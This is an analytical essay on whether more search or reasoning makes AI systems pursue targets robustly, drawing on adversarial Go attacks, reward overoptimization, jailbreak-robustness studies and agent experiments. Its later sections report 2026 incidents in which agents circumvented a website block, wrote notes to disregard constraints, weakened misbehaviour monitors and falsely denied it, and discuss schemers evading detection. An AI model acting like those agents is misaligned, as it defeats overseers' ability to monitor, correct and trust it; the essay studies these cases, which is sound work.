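The test also needs a baseline, because a stronger player wins more often against almost anyone. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest one for programs that play Go. They measure how fast a program's win rate against an attacker rises as the program searches more, and compare this with the rise against a copy of the program whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the attacker, it adds little robustness to that attacker.

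### A trap for a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when these experiments began. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program explores possible continuations before choosing a move. Each step of this exploration is a *visit*. KataGo suits the two-variable test because users can raise the number of visits per move without changing the network.

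In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat the Go program KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but these attackers played against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run its network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. An untrained attacker would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so each attacker started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

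The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Once a rule kept KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the patched program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The second attacker won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, although it otherwise plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs.

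Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's own developers introduced the first in December 2022, when they began playing a small share of its training games from positions containing such rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they replaced KataGo's usual kind of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. The usual kind processes the board by combining small neighbouring patches, and KataGo's developer suspected that this made large rings hard to judge.

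Each defence worked against the attackers it had already met, and none withstood newly trained ones. The transformer lost 78% of its games even with 65,536 visits per move, so the type of network was not the cause. The other results show what extra search did for KataGo:

| KataGo version | Attacker's win rate with less search by KataGo | Attacker's win rate with more search by KataGo |
|---|---|---|
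| 2022 network, no defence | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
| December 2023 network, trained on ring positions for a year | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 network, trained on them for longer | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| The same network, against a separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

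Every attacker used 600 visits per move. The attackers differ from row to row, so only the change within a row shows the effect of search.

### What the extra search bought

The results in every row change in the direction that the strong-search view predicts. More search made KataGo harder to beat, and in the last row it almost eliminated the problem.

The first row is less encouraging. At 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than any human player. Increasing its search about 2,400-fold, to 10 million visits, raised its own win rate from 3% to only 28% in a sample of 50 games. At that setting, a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. Tseng and colleagues' baseline shows a similar result for the defended networks, which gained less from extra search against the strongest attackers than against fixed copies of themselves.

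The likely reason is that KataGo evaluates positions in its search with the same network that misjudges rings. Search exposes the mistake only if some continuation gets close enough to the capture for the network to recognise it. If a program had to consider five moves at every turn, 2,400 times as much search would extend its search by fewer than five moves. KataGo searches more selectively than that, but it is still unlikely to follow a line of play that its network rates as safe.

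Training is also a search, and it gave similar results. After nine rounds, the defended network lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers from earlier rounds. The new attackers that beat it still used rings, whose shapes differed in ways that people found minor. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer said that there are combinatorially many kinds of fight around a ring, and that an attacker has little pressure to look for more once it has found one that works. Similarly, the policies in the sailing example passed a hundred test voyages and failed on others.

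These results also bear on Yudkowsky's argument that a strong AI won't miss a strategy that a person can see. KataGo could have saved its ring by capturing the attacker's small group inside it, but it missed this defence, which Tseng and colleagues estimate amateurs would find virtually every time. A program can therefore be far better than people on average and still overlook what a beginner would notice. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he was talking about an AI far more general than KataGo.

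The most recent KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the experiments can't show whether a Go program from late 2026 would have the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues thought a fully robust Go program might be possible, either by training against a far larger collection of attacks or by training with methods other than self-play.

### Opponents who look for weaknesses

One could reasonably object that an attacker is not an ordinary perturbation, because it is trained to exploit a particular opponent. The ring attacker trained for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor to find a flaw in KataGo. If a fatal position arose by chance in one game in a million, KataGo would be almost perfectly robust to ordinary opponents. But an attacker that could produce that position at will would beat it in nearly every game.

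Two other superhuman programs shared the flaw. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, when an amateur-level player should win none. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally make the game hopeless for him.

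Which perturbations matter depends on the question. Someone who wants a delivery drone to cope with the weather can largely ignore attackers. But in arguments about AI systems that resist correction, the perturbations come from people looking for a way to stop the system. The Go results are mildly reassuring here, since weaker players beat a much stronger one by studying it.

But the attackers had advantages that people might not have against a dangerous AI system. They could play a frozen copy as often as they liked, and KataGo didn't learn from its defeats. A person who lost a ring of stones this way would be suspicious of the next one. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while attackers are probing it. These would supplement the program's search with learning from experience, rather than with more search.

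Go also leaves out the kind of perturbation that most worries people, because KataGo can only place a stone or pass. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagined an unrestricted planner that wins at chess by having its user ask the grandmaster about a trip to Madrid. The grandmaster realises that the planner knows about an affair, and loses on purpose. This would work even if the user later blundered, so a search for the plan most likely to win might well choose it. KataGo could not find a similar plan with any number of visits.

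### Keeping the best of *n* answers

Language models allow a simpler version of the test. In *best-of-n sampling*, someone asks a model the same question *n* times, scores the answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's outcome pump, which re-runs events until it gets an acceptable result. The best of *n* answers ranks, on average, in about the top 1/*n* of everything the model might have written, so the procedure provides about log₂ *n* bits of optimization, or about 10 bits for the best of 1,024 answers.

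One can also calculate how far the selection moves the model away from its usual behaviour. The standard measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. To get it, take each answer that might win, work out how many times likelier the selection has made it, and average the logarithm of that number over the winners. If no two answers tie, the result is

divergence = log₂ *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* ln 2) bits

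The formula comes from ranking all possible answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An answer of rank *u* wins if the other *n* − 1 answers all rank below it, which has probability *u*^(*n*−1). Any of the *n* answers could be the winner, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer of rank *u* by *n* × *u*^(*n*−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives the formula. For large *n* the divergence is about 1.44 bits less than log₂ *n*, because the winner is not always from the very top of the ranking.

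Since *u* is never more than 1, the selection can make any particular answer at most *n* times as likely as before. Soares described how search could lead to robust pursuit if the best plan is to start a system that pursues the target, and this bound limits how often search will select such a plan. If one answer in 100 contains such a plan and those answers score highest, the best of 1,000 will contain one 99.996% of the time. If only one answer in a billion does, the best of 1,000 will contain one at most one time in a million. How much search is dangerous therefore depends on how likely the model already was to write such a plan.

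Best-of-*n* does not itself pursue a goal, and once it has returned an answer, it does not respond to changes in circumstances, whether *n* was ten or a million. Any robustness to such changes has to come from the answer's content and from whoever acts on it.

### When the scorer is only a proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), studied what happens when the scores are slightly wrong. Human judgement is expensive, so they used a large *reward model*, a network that scores answers, in place of a human judge. They trained other reward models on its verdicts, selected answers using these proxies, and checked how the judge rated the winners. As *n* grew, the proxy's score kept rising, but the judge's score rose, levelled off and then fell. It followed a simple curve:

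judge's score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the divergence, measured with natural logarithms, and *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. The score starts at zero, for a single unselected answer. With the made-up values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the curve gives these results:

| Answers sampled | Bits of optimization | Divergence | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 2.6 bits | 0.99 |
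| 1,024 | 10 | 8.6 bits | 1.25 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 18.6 bits | 1.01 |

In this example, keeping the best of a million answers is hardly better than keeping the best of 16. The bug in the footbridge program had the same effect, because comparing more designs made a flimsy winner more likely. If we treat the proxy's errors as the perturbation, more search narrows the range of perturbations the system can withstand, because errors too rare to matter among 16 answers can decide the winner among a million.

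This decline can be avoided. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-*n* suffers from it when *n* is large. The paper also introduces a selection method that is pessimistic about uncertain scores, and proves that its results don't get worse as it samples more. Here too, the remedy was to change how the search uses its scores.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

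Mathematics nearly removes the proxy problem, because a computer can check a proof step by step. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of writing a correct proof on each attempt, sampling 100,000 attempts and keeping any that pass the check will produce a correct proof 99.995% of the time. More sampling only raises that chance.

The most famous result of this kind concerns the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain points where a function called zeta equals zero all lie on one line, which would tell mathematicians how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with its model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous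 problem*. The article also reports that a group of independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

A checker will also certify a correct proof of the wrong theorem, which is the main way a proxy can still fail here. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the theorem in the files is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

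Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks, and Alpöge chose the direction. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, they started from a 1969 result by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in an easier setting, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude then supplied tens of equally striking ideas and "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he is not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument. In a news report that appears in Off the Kuff's *Has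 the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

An earlier attempt in 2026 had much less human guidance. Anthropic reports that a member of staff told an unreleased research version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. According to RBC-Ukraine's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів*, the employee had no special mathematical training, and the model coordinated the work itself for a day and a half. It tried 650 ideas and divided the work among 60 subagents, copies of a model that each take on part of a task. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

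On the two-variable test, this is strong search combined with robustness to one kind of perturbation. When an idea failed, the system tried another, so it was not following a fixed plan. In the six-week collaboration, some of that persistence came from Alpöge, so not all of it should be credited to Claude. Neither attempt tested what Claude would do if someone took away its computers or told it to stop.

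### What the proof tells against

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. The actual proof took six weeks on computers that people had provided. This is evidence against the claim that nearly every workable plan for such a hard task involves seizing resources, and it supports Ngo's guess that the argument fails at this rung of his ladder.

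Mowshowitz had disagreed in the same discussion, writing that it would be foolish to attack the hypothesis directly unless it was already fairly easy for the one attempting it. That condition may save his argument, because a problem that defeated people for 167 years could be within direct reach of a system with enough mathematical ability, which would not need to gather power first. The proof therefore shows that difficulty for humans is a poor guide to when a search will favour gathering resources, but it leaves open whether a system would do so on a task that was hard for the system itself.

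The result is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he had already made an exception for mathematics in the 2021 debate. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, and Yudkowsky answered that it ruled out very little. But the theorem prover he thought possible would rely on deep search and shallow patterns, and would not understand mathematics as deeply as people do.

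Ngo instead had in mind a system that understands mathematics better than people and still has no goals in the world. Yudkowsky was more doubtful about that. People prove theorems with abilities that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with one another, so he thought a deep ability to prove theorems might carry over to making handaxes and manipulating people. He expected an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics to be fairly safe at the level of a "village idiot", but was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

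Claude doesn't settle this disagreement, because it is a general-purpose model, unlike either of the systems they described. It learned from a very wide range of human writing, and it also writes software and carries out tasks for its users. If it can plan and persuade, those abilities may come from the rest of its training rather than from mathematics. A better experiment would train a system only on mathematics until it could prove theorems of this difficulty, then test whether it had gained any skill at acting in the world.

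The proof is better evidence about the order in which AI systems gain abilities. Ngo hoped that the first systems to do groundbreaking science would be comparatively bad at the sort of task that taking over the world requires, even if they were not narrow. So far, that hope is consistent with a model surpassing professional mathematicians while related models still design useless tests for AI systems. Understanding AI similarly suggests that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that such models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

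Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who was alarmed by the proof, though more by the methods than by the prover. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compared the news to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that might reach that level.

The sampling results suggest that testability matters so much because search keeps finding better answers when the scorer can't be gamed. A proof checker is very hard to game, but tests of how a system acts in the world are usually easier. For example, a developer can check whether an AI system running a shop made a profit, but a system that profited by deceiving customers would pass the same check. Training against such tests could still produce a system that is very good at getting past obstacles,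 since a shop that copes with late deliveries and rival sellers earns more than one that doesn't.

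## Evidence from language-model agents

One good answer isn't enough to run a shop, because the system has to keep working towards its target through weeks of unexpected events. Most AI systems that do such work are *language-model agents*. These are language models that can act through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and that receive the result of each action before choosing the next. They therefore run closed-loop, unlike a printed plan.

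Researchers can apply the two-variable test used on KataGo to language-model agents by measuring whether agents pursue their targets more consistently when the model is more capable and when it has more time to reason. Longer reasoning is the closer counterpart of KataGo's visits because it adds search while the system runs. Comparisons between models are harder to interpret because the models differ in training as well as capability.

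### Abilities that agents leave unused

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks some ability, or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as follows:

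goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Suppose an agent has to pick two blocks and build the tallest tower it can. Random picks would average 15 cm, the agent's towers average 17 cm, and it would reach 18 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it can. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. An agent that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does its best.

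Everitt and colleagues estimated the score each model would get if it fully used its abilities. They tested the model on each part of a task separately, then simulated its score on the whole task if it did every part as well as it had in those tests. They used eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. Each measurement of a block had a random error of about 10%, and the agents could measure as often as they liked.

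Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. They all measured blocks fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower without doing so. With blocks of 9 and 10 cm, one measurement of each puts them in the wrong order about 23% of the time, compared with about 1% for nine measurements of each.

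One task directly tested robustness by having the agent build two towers of nearly equal height while the simulation replaced one action in five with a random one and added an irrelevant passage to one update in five. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly flawless at building towers when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models on the whole task.

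These results favour the view that robust pursuit is a separate property, since the models most capable at a part of the task were often not the ones that used that ability most fully. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" only slightly narrowed the gap between its ability and its use of that ability. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most goal-directed models, were also among the newest, so developers may have been improving ability and robust pursuit together. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out reasoning models, which often made up the simulation's replies. An agent that stops measuring early may be serving another goal, such as brevity, which developers often train models for.

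The block experiments measure pursuit of a goal that the experimenter has chosen. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a formal measure that can also look for unknown goals. Roughly, it is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues some goal, with some level of skill, than by assuming that it chooses at random. Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse runs towards the cheese 80% of the time, the measure is

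0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always runs away from it, since both are equally predictable. The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score if its "goal" is to take exactly the actions it takes. This is another form of the problem of choosing a target after the fact.

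### Keeping a goal under pressure

An agent may use its abilities fully and still drift towards a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. In some runs they told the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and in others to maximise profit. Staff and investors then sent messages arguing for the other goal, but never ordered the agent to change. The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget spent on suitable stocks. If an agent spends 80% on them without the pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

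The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents that had to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those that had to make profits. In the profit runs, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most, with scores above 0.9. Messages caused the most drift when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be. The agents may therefore have been following one trained goal at the expense of another, rather than becoming worse at pursuing goals in general. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their only one nearly eliminated the drift.

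A harder version produced a different ranking. The agents first had to maximise profits, as a step towards cutting emissions later, and then recognise when to switch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its purchases in all 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, though it was sometimes slow to sell the old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds.

Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. Replacing the profit phase with filler of the same length mostly produced much less drift, so the length of the record did not explain it. Replacing the agents' own earlier replies with gibberish produced more drift as the gibberish accumulated. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The result fits the running-total experiment, in which a history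 full of errors made later errors more likely.

If agents do copy their own earlier actions, some of their apparent steadiness is habit. An agent that has bought low-emission stocks for 30 rounds can buy them in the 31st by repeating itself, and needs to remember its goal only when the right action changes. The switching runs are therefore the better test of robust pursuit. The strongest model did best in those runs, which favours the view that greater capability makes agents steadier. However, Arike and colleagues warn that the simulation was already too easy to reveal drift in the strongest agents, and they recommend longer and more complex tasks for later models.

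### More time to reason

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini were harder to attack when they reasoned for longer. The researchers measured how often attackers could get the models to break a rule or give a wrong answer. When the rule was unambiguous, the attackers' success rate often fell towards zero as reasoning increased. The models had no special training against these attacks.

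Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between hardly differed. Attacks that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. This is good evidence for the strong-search view, since the extra reasoning that improves a model's ordinary answers also helped it withstand interference.

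As with KataGo, the extra search had limits. When a rule was ambiguous, attackers kept finding requests that it did not clearly cover, and longer reasoning gave little protection. Checking an answer against a rule more carefully doesn't help if the rule doesn't settle the case. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but made models consistently *less* robust when outsiders had access to the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, for instance because their developers trained them on attacks. In these experiments, search seems to amplify robustness that models gained in training.

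Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, the model has to say how many fruits it has after reading that it has an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions came to depend more on sleep and stress. Showing it a few examples of students with their real grades largely fixed this.

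The fix is consistent with the sailing example, in which more computation could not replace information about the gusts. Without examples, longer reasoning gave the model more chances to settle on a plausible theory, and nothing in the task corrected it. The same difference may explain why Zaremba and colleagues found a benefit, since an unambiguous rule gives the model something fixed to check its answers against.

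Some of the most striking figures are weaker evidence than they look. When the fruit question contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. But Gema and colleagues had not set those lengths, and a model may reason for longer because it is already getting the question wrong. When they did set the amount of reasoning, R1's accuracy showed no such fall. They also designed the tasks to expose failures, and longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic tests.

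The study also included questions about being switched off, which bear on whether a model has a target of its own. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1. These are answers to multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks "I am not okay with that" has not tried to prevent a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 often questioned whether the preference was real. The differences between models count against any simple rule that more reasoning makes a model want to continue.

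### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A system that robustly pursues the wrong target should miss the right one in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to ask how AI systems fail. Suppose two heating devices should keep a room at 20 degrees. One always produces 18 degrees, while the other produces 18 on half the nights and 22 on the rest. Both are 2 degrees off every night, so both have an average squared error of 4. The first device's error is all *bias*, which is the gap between its average result and the target. The second averages exactly 20, so its error is all *variance*, the spread of its results around their own average. In general,

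error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

The first device has an incoherence of 0% and the second 100%. Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. They used tasks that included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They generally ran each item at least 30 times and adapted the formula to the task. For the software repairs, for example, they calculated squared error from the pass or fail result of each test.

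The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took more reasoning and on repairs that took more actions. Among answers to the same question, those longer than the median were also more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about as accurate. By contrast, setting a larger reasoning budget made most models slightly less incoherent, possibly because they used some of the extra reasoning to correct mistakes.

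Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions their remaining errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models, while on the hardest questions they were about as consistent or less so, though this trend was noisy.

An experiment on small networks bears most directly on the dispute over search and pursuit. Each network learned to imitate, step by step, a program that descends to the minimum of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The ability to identify the minimum improved faster than the ability to reach it reliably, as one would expect if identifying a target and pursuing it consistently were separate abilities.

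Averaging several answers reduced the variance. If bias² is 1 and variance is 3, incoherence is 75%. Averaging three independent answers cuts the variance to 1 and the incoherence to 50%. But an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't average over other attempts. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems will more often fail unpredictably, as in industrial accidents, than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. They also stress that a language model is not an optimizer until someone trains it to be one.

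### What scatter can hide

The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to measuring incoherence with a ratio. If a model's variance is one in a thousand and its bias one in a million, it counts as highly incoherent although it hardly ever errs. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, as does a rock. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that having a model with such tiny errors would be a much better position to be in, and that simple measurements are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. The first point is fair, but it is reassuring because the errors are small, whatever the ratio is.

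A commenter on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* asked how agents could be getting less coherent while companies compete to lengthen the tasks their agents can finish. Both can happen because the hot mess paper measures incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose one model has a bias² of 6 and a variance of 4, and its successor has 0.5 and 1.5. Incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, although the successor is less biased and less erratic. Growing time horizons are therefore compatible with the paper's measurements, but "incoherent" is a misleading description of the newer model.

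A more serious problem with using the result against fears of robust pursuit is that the measure compares separate runs of the same task, whereas the danger lies in how steadily an agent pursues its target within a single bad run. Suppose an agent does its job properly in 99 runs out of 100, and in the remaining run skilfully steals data and evades everyone who tries to stop it. If a theft scores 1 and an honest run scores 0, the average is 0.01, so bias² is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099, which makes the error 99% incoherent. According to the critique, the paper basically rules out schemers by assumption. They would be even harder to detect this way, because a schemer that recognised every test would add nothing to either bias or variance.

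*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment does not establish that longer reasoning makes answers more scattered, because hard questions could cause both. Comparing long and short answers to the same question controls for difficulty, but models might also reason for longer because they are already confused. This may have happened in the logic puzzles that Gema and colleagues set, where the longest answers were full of second thoughts as models tried to resolve contradictions. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the paper's single measure combines at least three problems with different causes and remedies.

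The measurements still support a limited version of the separate-property view. On the hardest questions, larger models came closer to the right answer on average but did not become correspondingly steadier, which counts against the idea that steadiness comes automatically with ability. However, all these studies used models from 2025 or earlier and tasks with definite right answers, and nobody was trying to stop the agent.

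### The incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026

Newer agents have encountered human-imposed restrictions outside such experiments. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents took unauthorised actions. The earliest was in January and the latest on 6 October, and most were in May or June. In one case, a model that OpenAI described as "highly persistent" was doing a research task when a government website blocked its access. The model got around the restriction and took the data. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning.

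That looks much more like robust pursuit than like scatter, because when something blocked the agent's first route, the agent reached the same target by another. But the target was apparently the data it needed for its assigned task, so the case doesn't show that the model had a goal of its own.

Other cases are harder to interpret this way. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes a mixed set of incidents from September. One model published its own file to meet a request to cite a web source, which plainly served the task. Another, unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes telling itself to disregard its constraints, and described itself as free of the obligations of other chatbots. OpenAI found 27 such notes. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the instructions were unrelated to the model's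 task. It is unclear from the number of notes alone whether they express a lasting aim or are a strange piece of text that the model reproduced without acting on it.

In October, OpenAI described two agents that, while doing routine coding work, had weakened its systems for detecting misbehaviour. One of them then falsely denied doing so. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, OpenAI had not yet determined whether the models were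 overzealous in following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

The cases show that some agents get past obstacles without being asked to, but they can't show how common this is. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes OpenAI's own warning that reports of individual instances do not reflect how often its models misbehave. The cases also can't show that more capable models do this more, since nobody gave a weaker model the same jobs under the same conditions.

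They do suggest how training could produce such behaviour. Forlini cites deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio's argument that automated graders may have rewarded earlier cheating because they did not detect it. In the government website case, the grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag what the agent had done.

Training can make agents more likely to get round restrictions even if the grader misses only a few of the runs that do so. Suppose that agents meet a restriction in 1,000 training runs. In 900 they give up and receive no reward, and in 100 they get round it and finish the task. Even if the grader catches half of those 100, all 50 rewards go to runs that got round the restriction, so training makes such runs more common. The training process is searching in a way that selects for getting past obstacles, as the causal version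 of the strong-search view predicts. The effect depends on what the grader rewards, however, and rewarding agents for stopping and reporting the restriction would have the opposite effect.

### Whose target the agent is pursuing

The term "over-persistence" suggests that the agent was trying too hard to do what someone had asked. It may instead have had a goal of its own, such as avoiding monitoring. We can't tell which from a single incident, because either kind of agent would switch off a monitor that interfered with its work.

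MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect a distant outcome only by affecting a nearer one, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. So if a stalled monitor is the only thing stopping an agent from finishing a job, an agent that cares only about the job will look at least as intent on removing the monitor. Watching more incidents of the same kind might therefore not reveal which goal the agent has. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from those that merely fit the observed behaviour, since a true goal should keep predicting the system's behaviour when conditions change.

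The way to find out is to change the obstacle, the instruction and the setting one at a time and see what stays constant. Suppose an agent has to move a program to a new server and a monitor stalls the work. The two explanations then lead to different predictions:

| What the experimenter changes | An agent persisting on the given task | An agent with its own target of avoiding monitoring |
|---|---|---|
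| Obstacle: the monitor no longer slows the work | Leaves the monitor alone | Still weakens it |
| Obstacle: a spell-checker stalls the work instead | Disables the spell-checker | Has no special reason to touch the spell-checker |
| Instruction: the monitor must stay on even if the move fails | Keeps it on and reports the failure | Looks for another way to weaken it |
| Instruction: the user cancels the move | Stops | May go on trying to weaken the monitor |
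| Setting: a different job, with different tools | Removes whatever blocks the new job | Weakens monitoring there too |

Suppose the agent weakens the monitor in 60 of 200 runs when the monitor stalls the work and in 2 of 200 when it doesn't, and disables an equally obstructive spell-checker in 58 of 200. The agent is then removing obstacles of any kind. If the three figures are instead 60, 55 and 3, it is reacting to the monitoring. If it weakens monitors, spell-checkers and harmless components about equally often, whether or not they are in the way, it may have no stable target, and Hägele and colleagues' picture of accidents fits best. Changing everything at once would be much less informative, because if the behaviour stopped, nobody would know which change had stopped it.

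Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI has similar plans to build paired evaluations, let agents continue repeatedly from the same point, and examine the models' internal activity. Restarting from the same point makes rare behaviour easier to study. If an agent weakens a monitor in one run out of 1,000, there is a 90% chance that it won't do so in any of 100 fresh runs. If it does so 30% of the time once it has reached the critical moment, 100 restarts from there will yield about 30 cases to compare. But these restarts show only how the agent behaves at that moment, so the experimenter still needs to test other jobs and settings.

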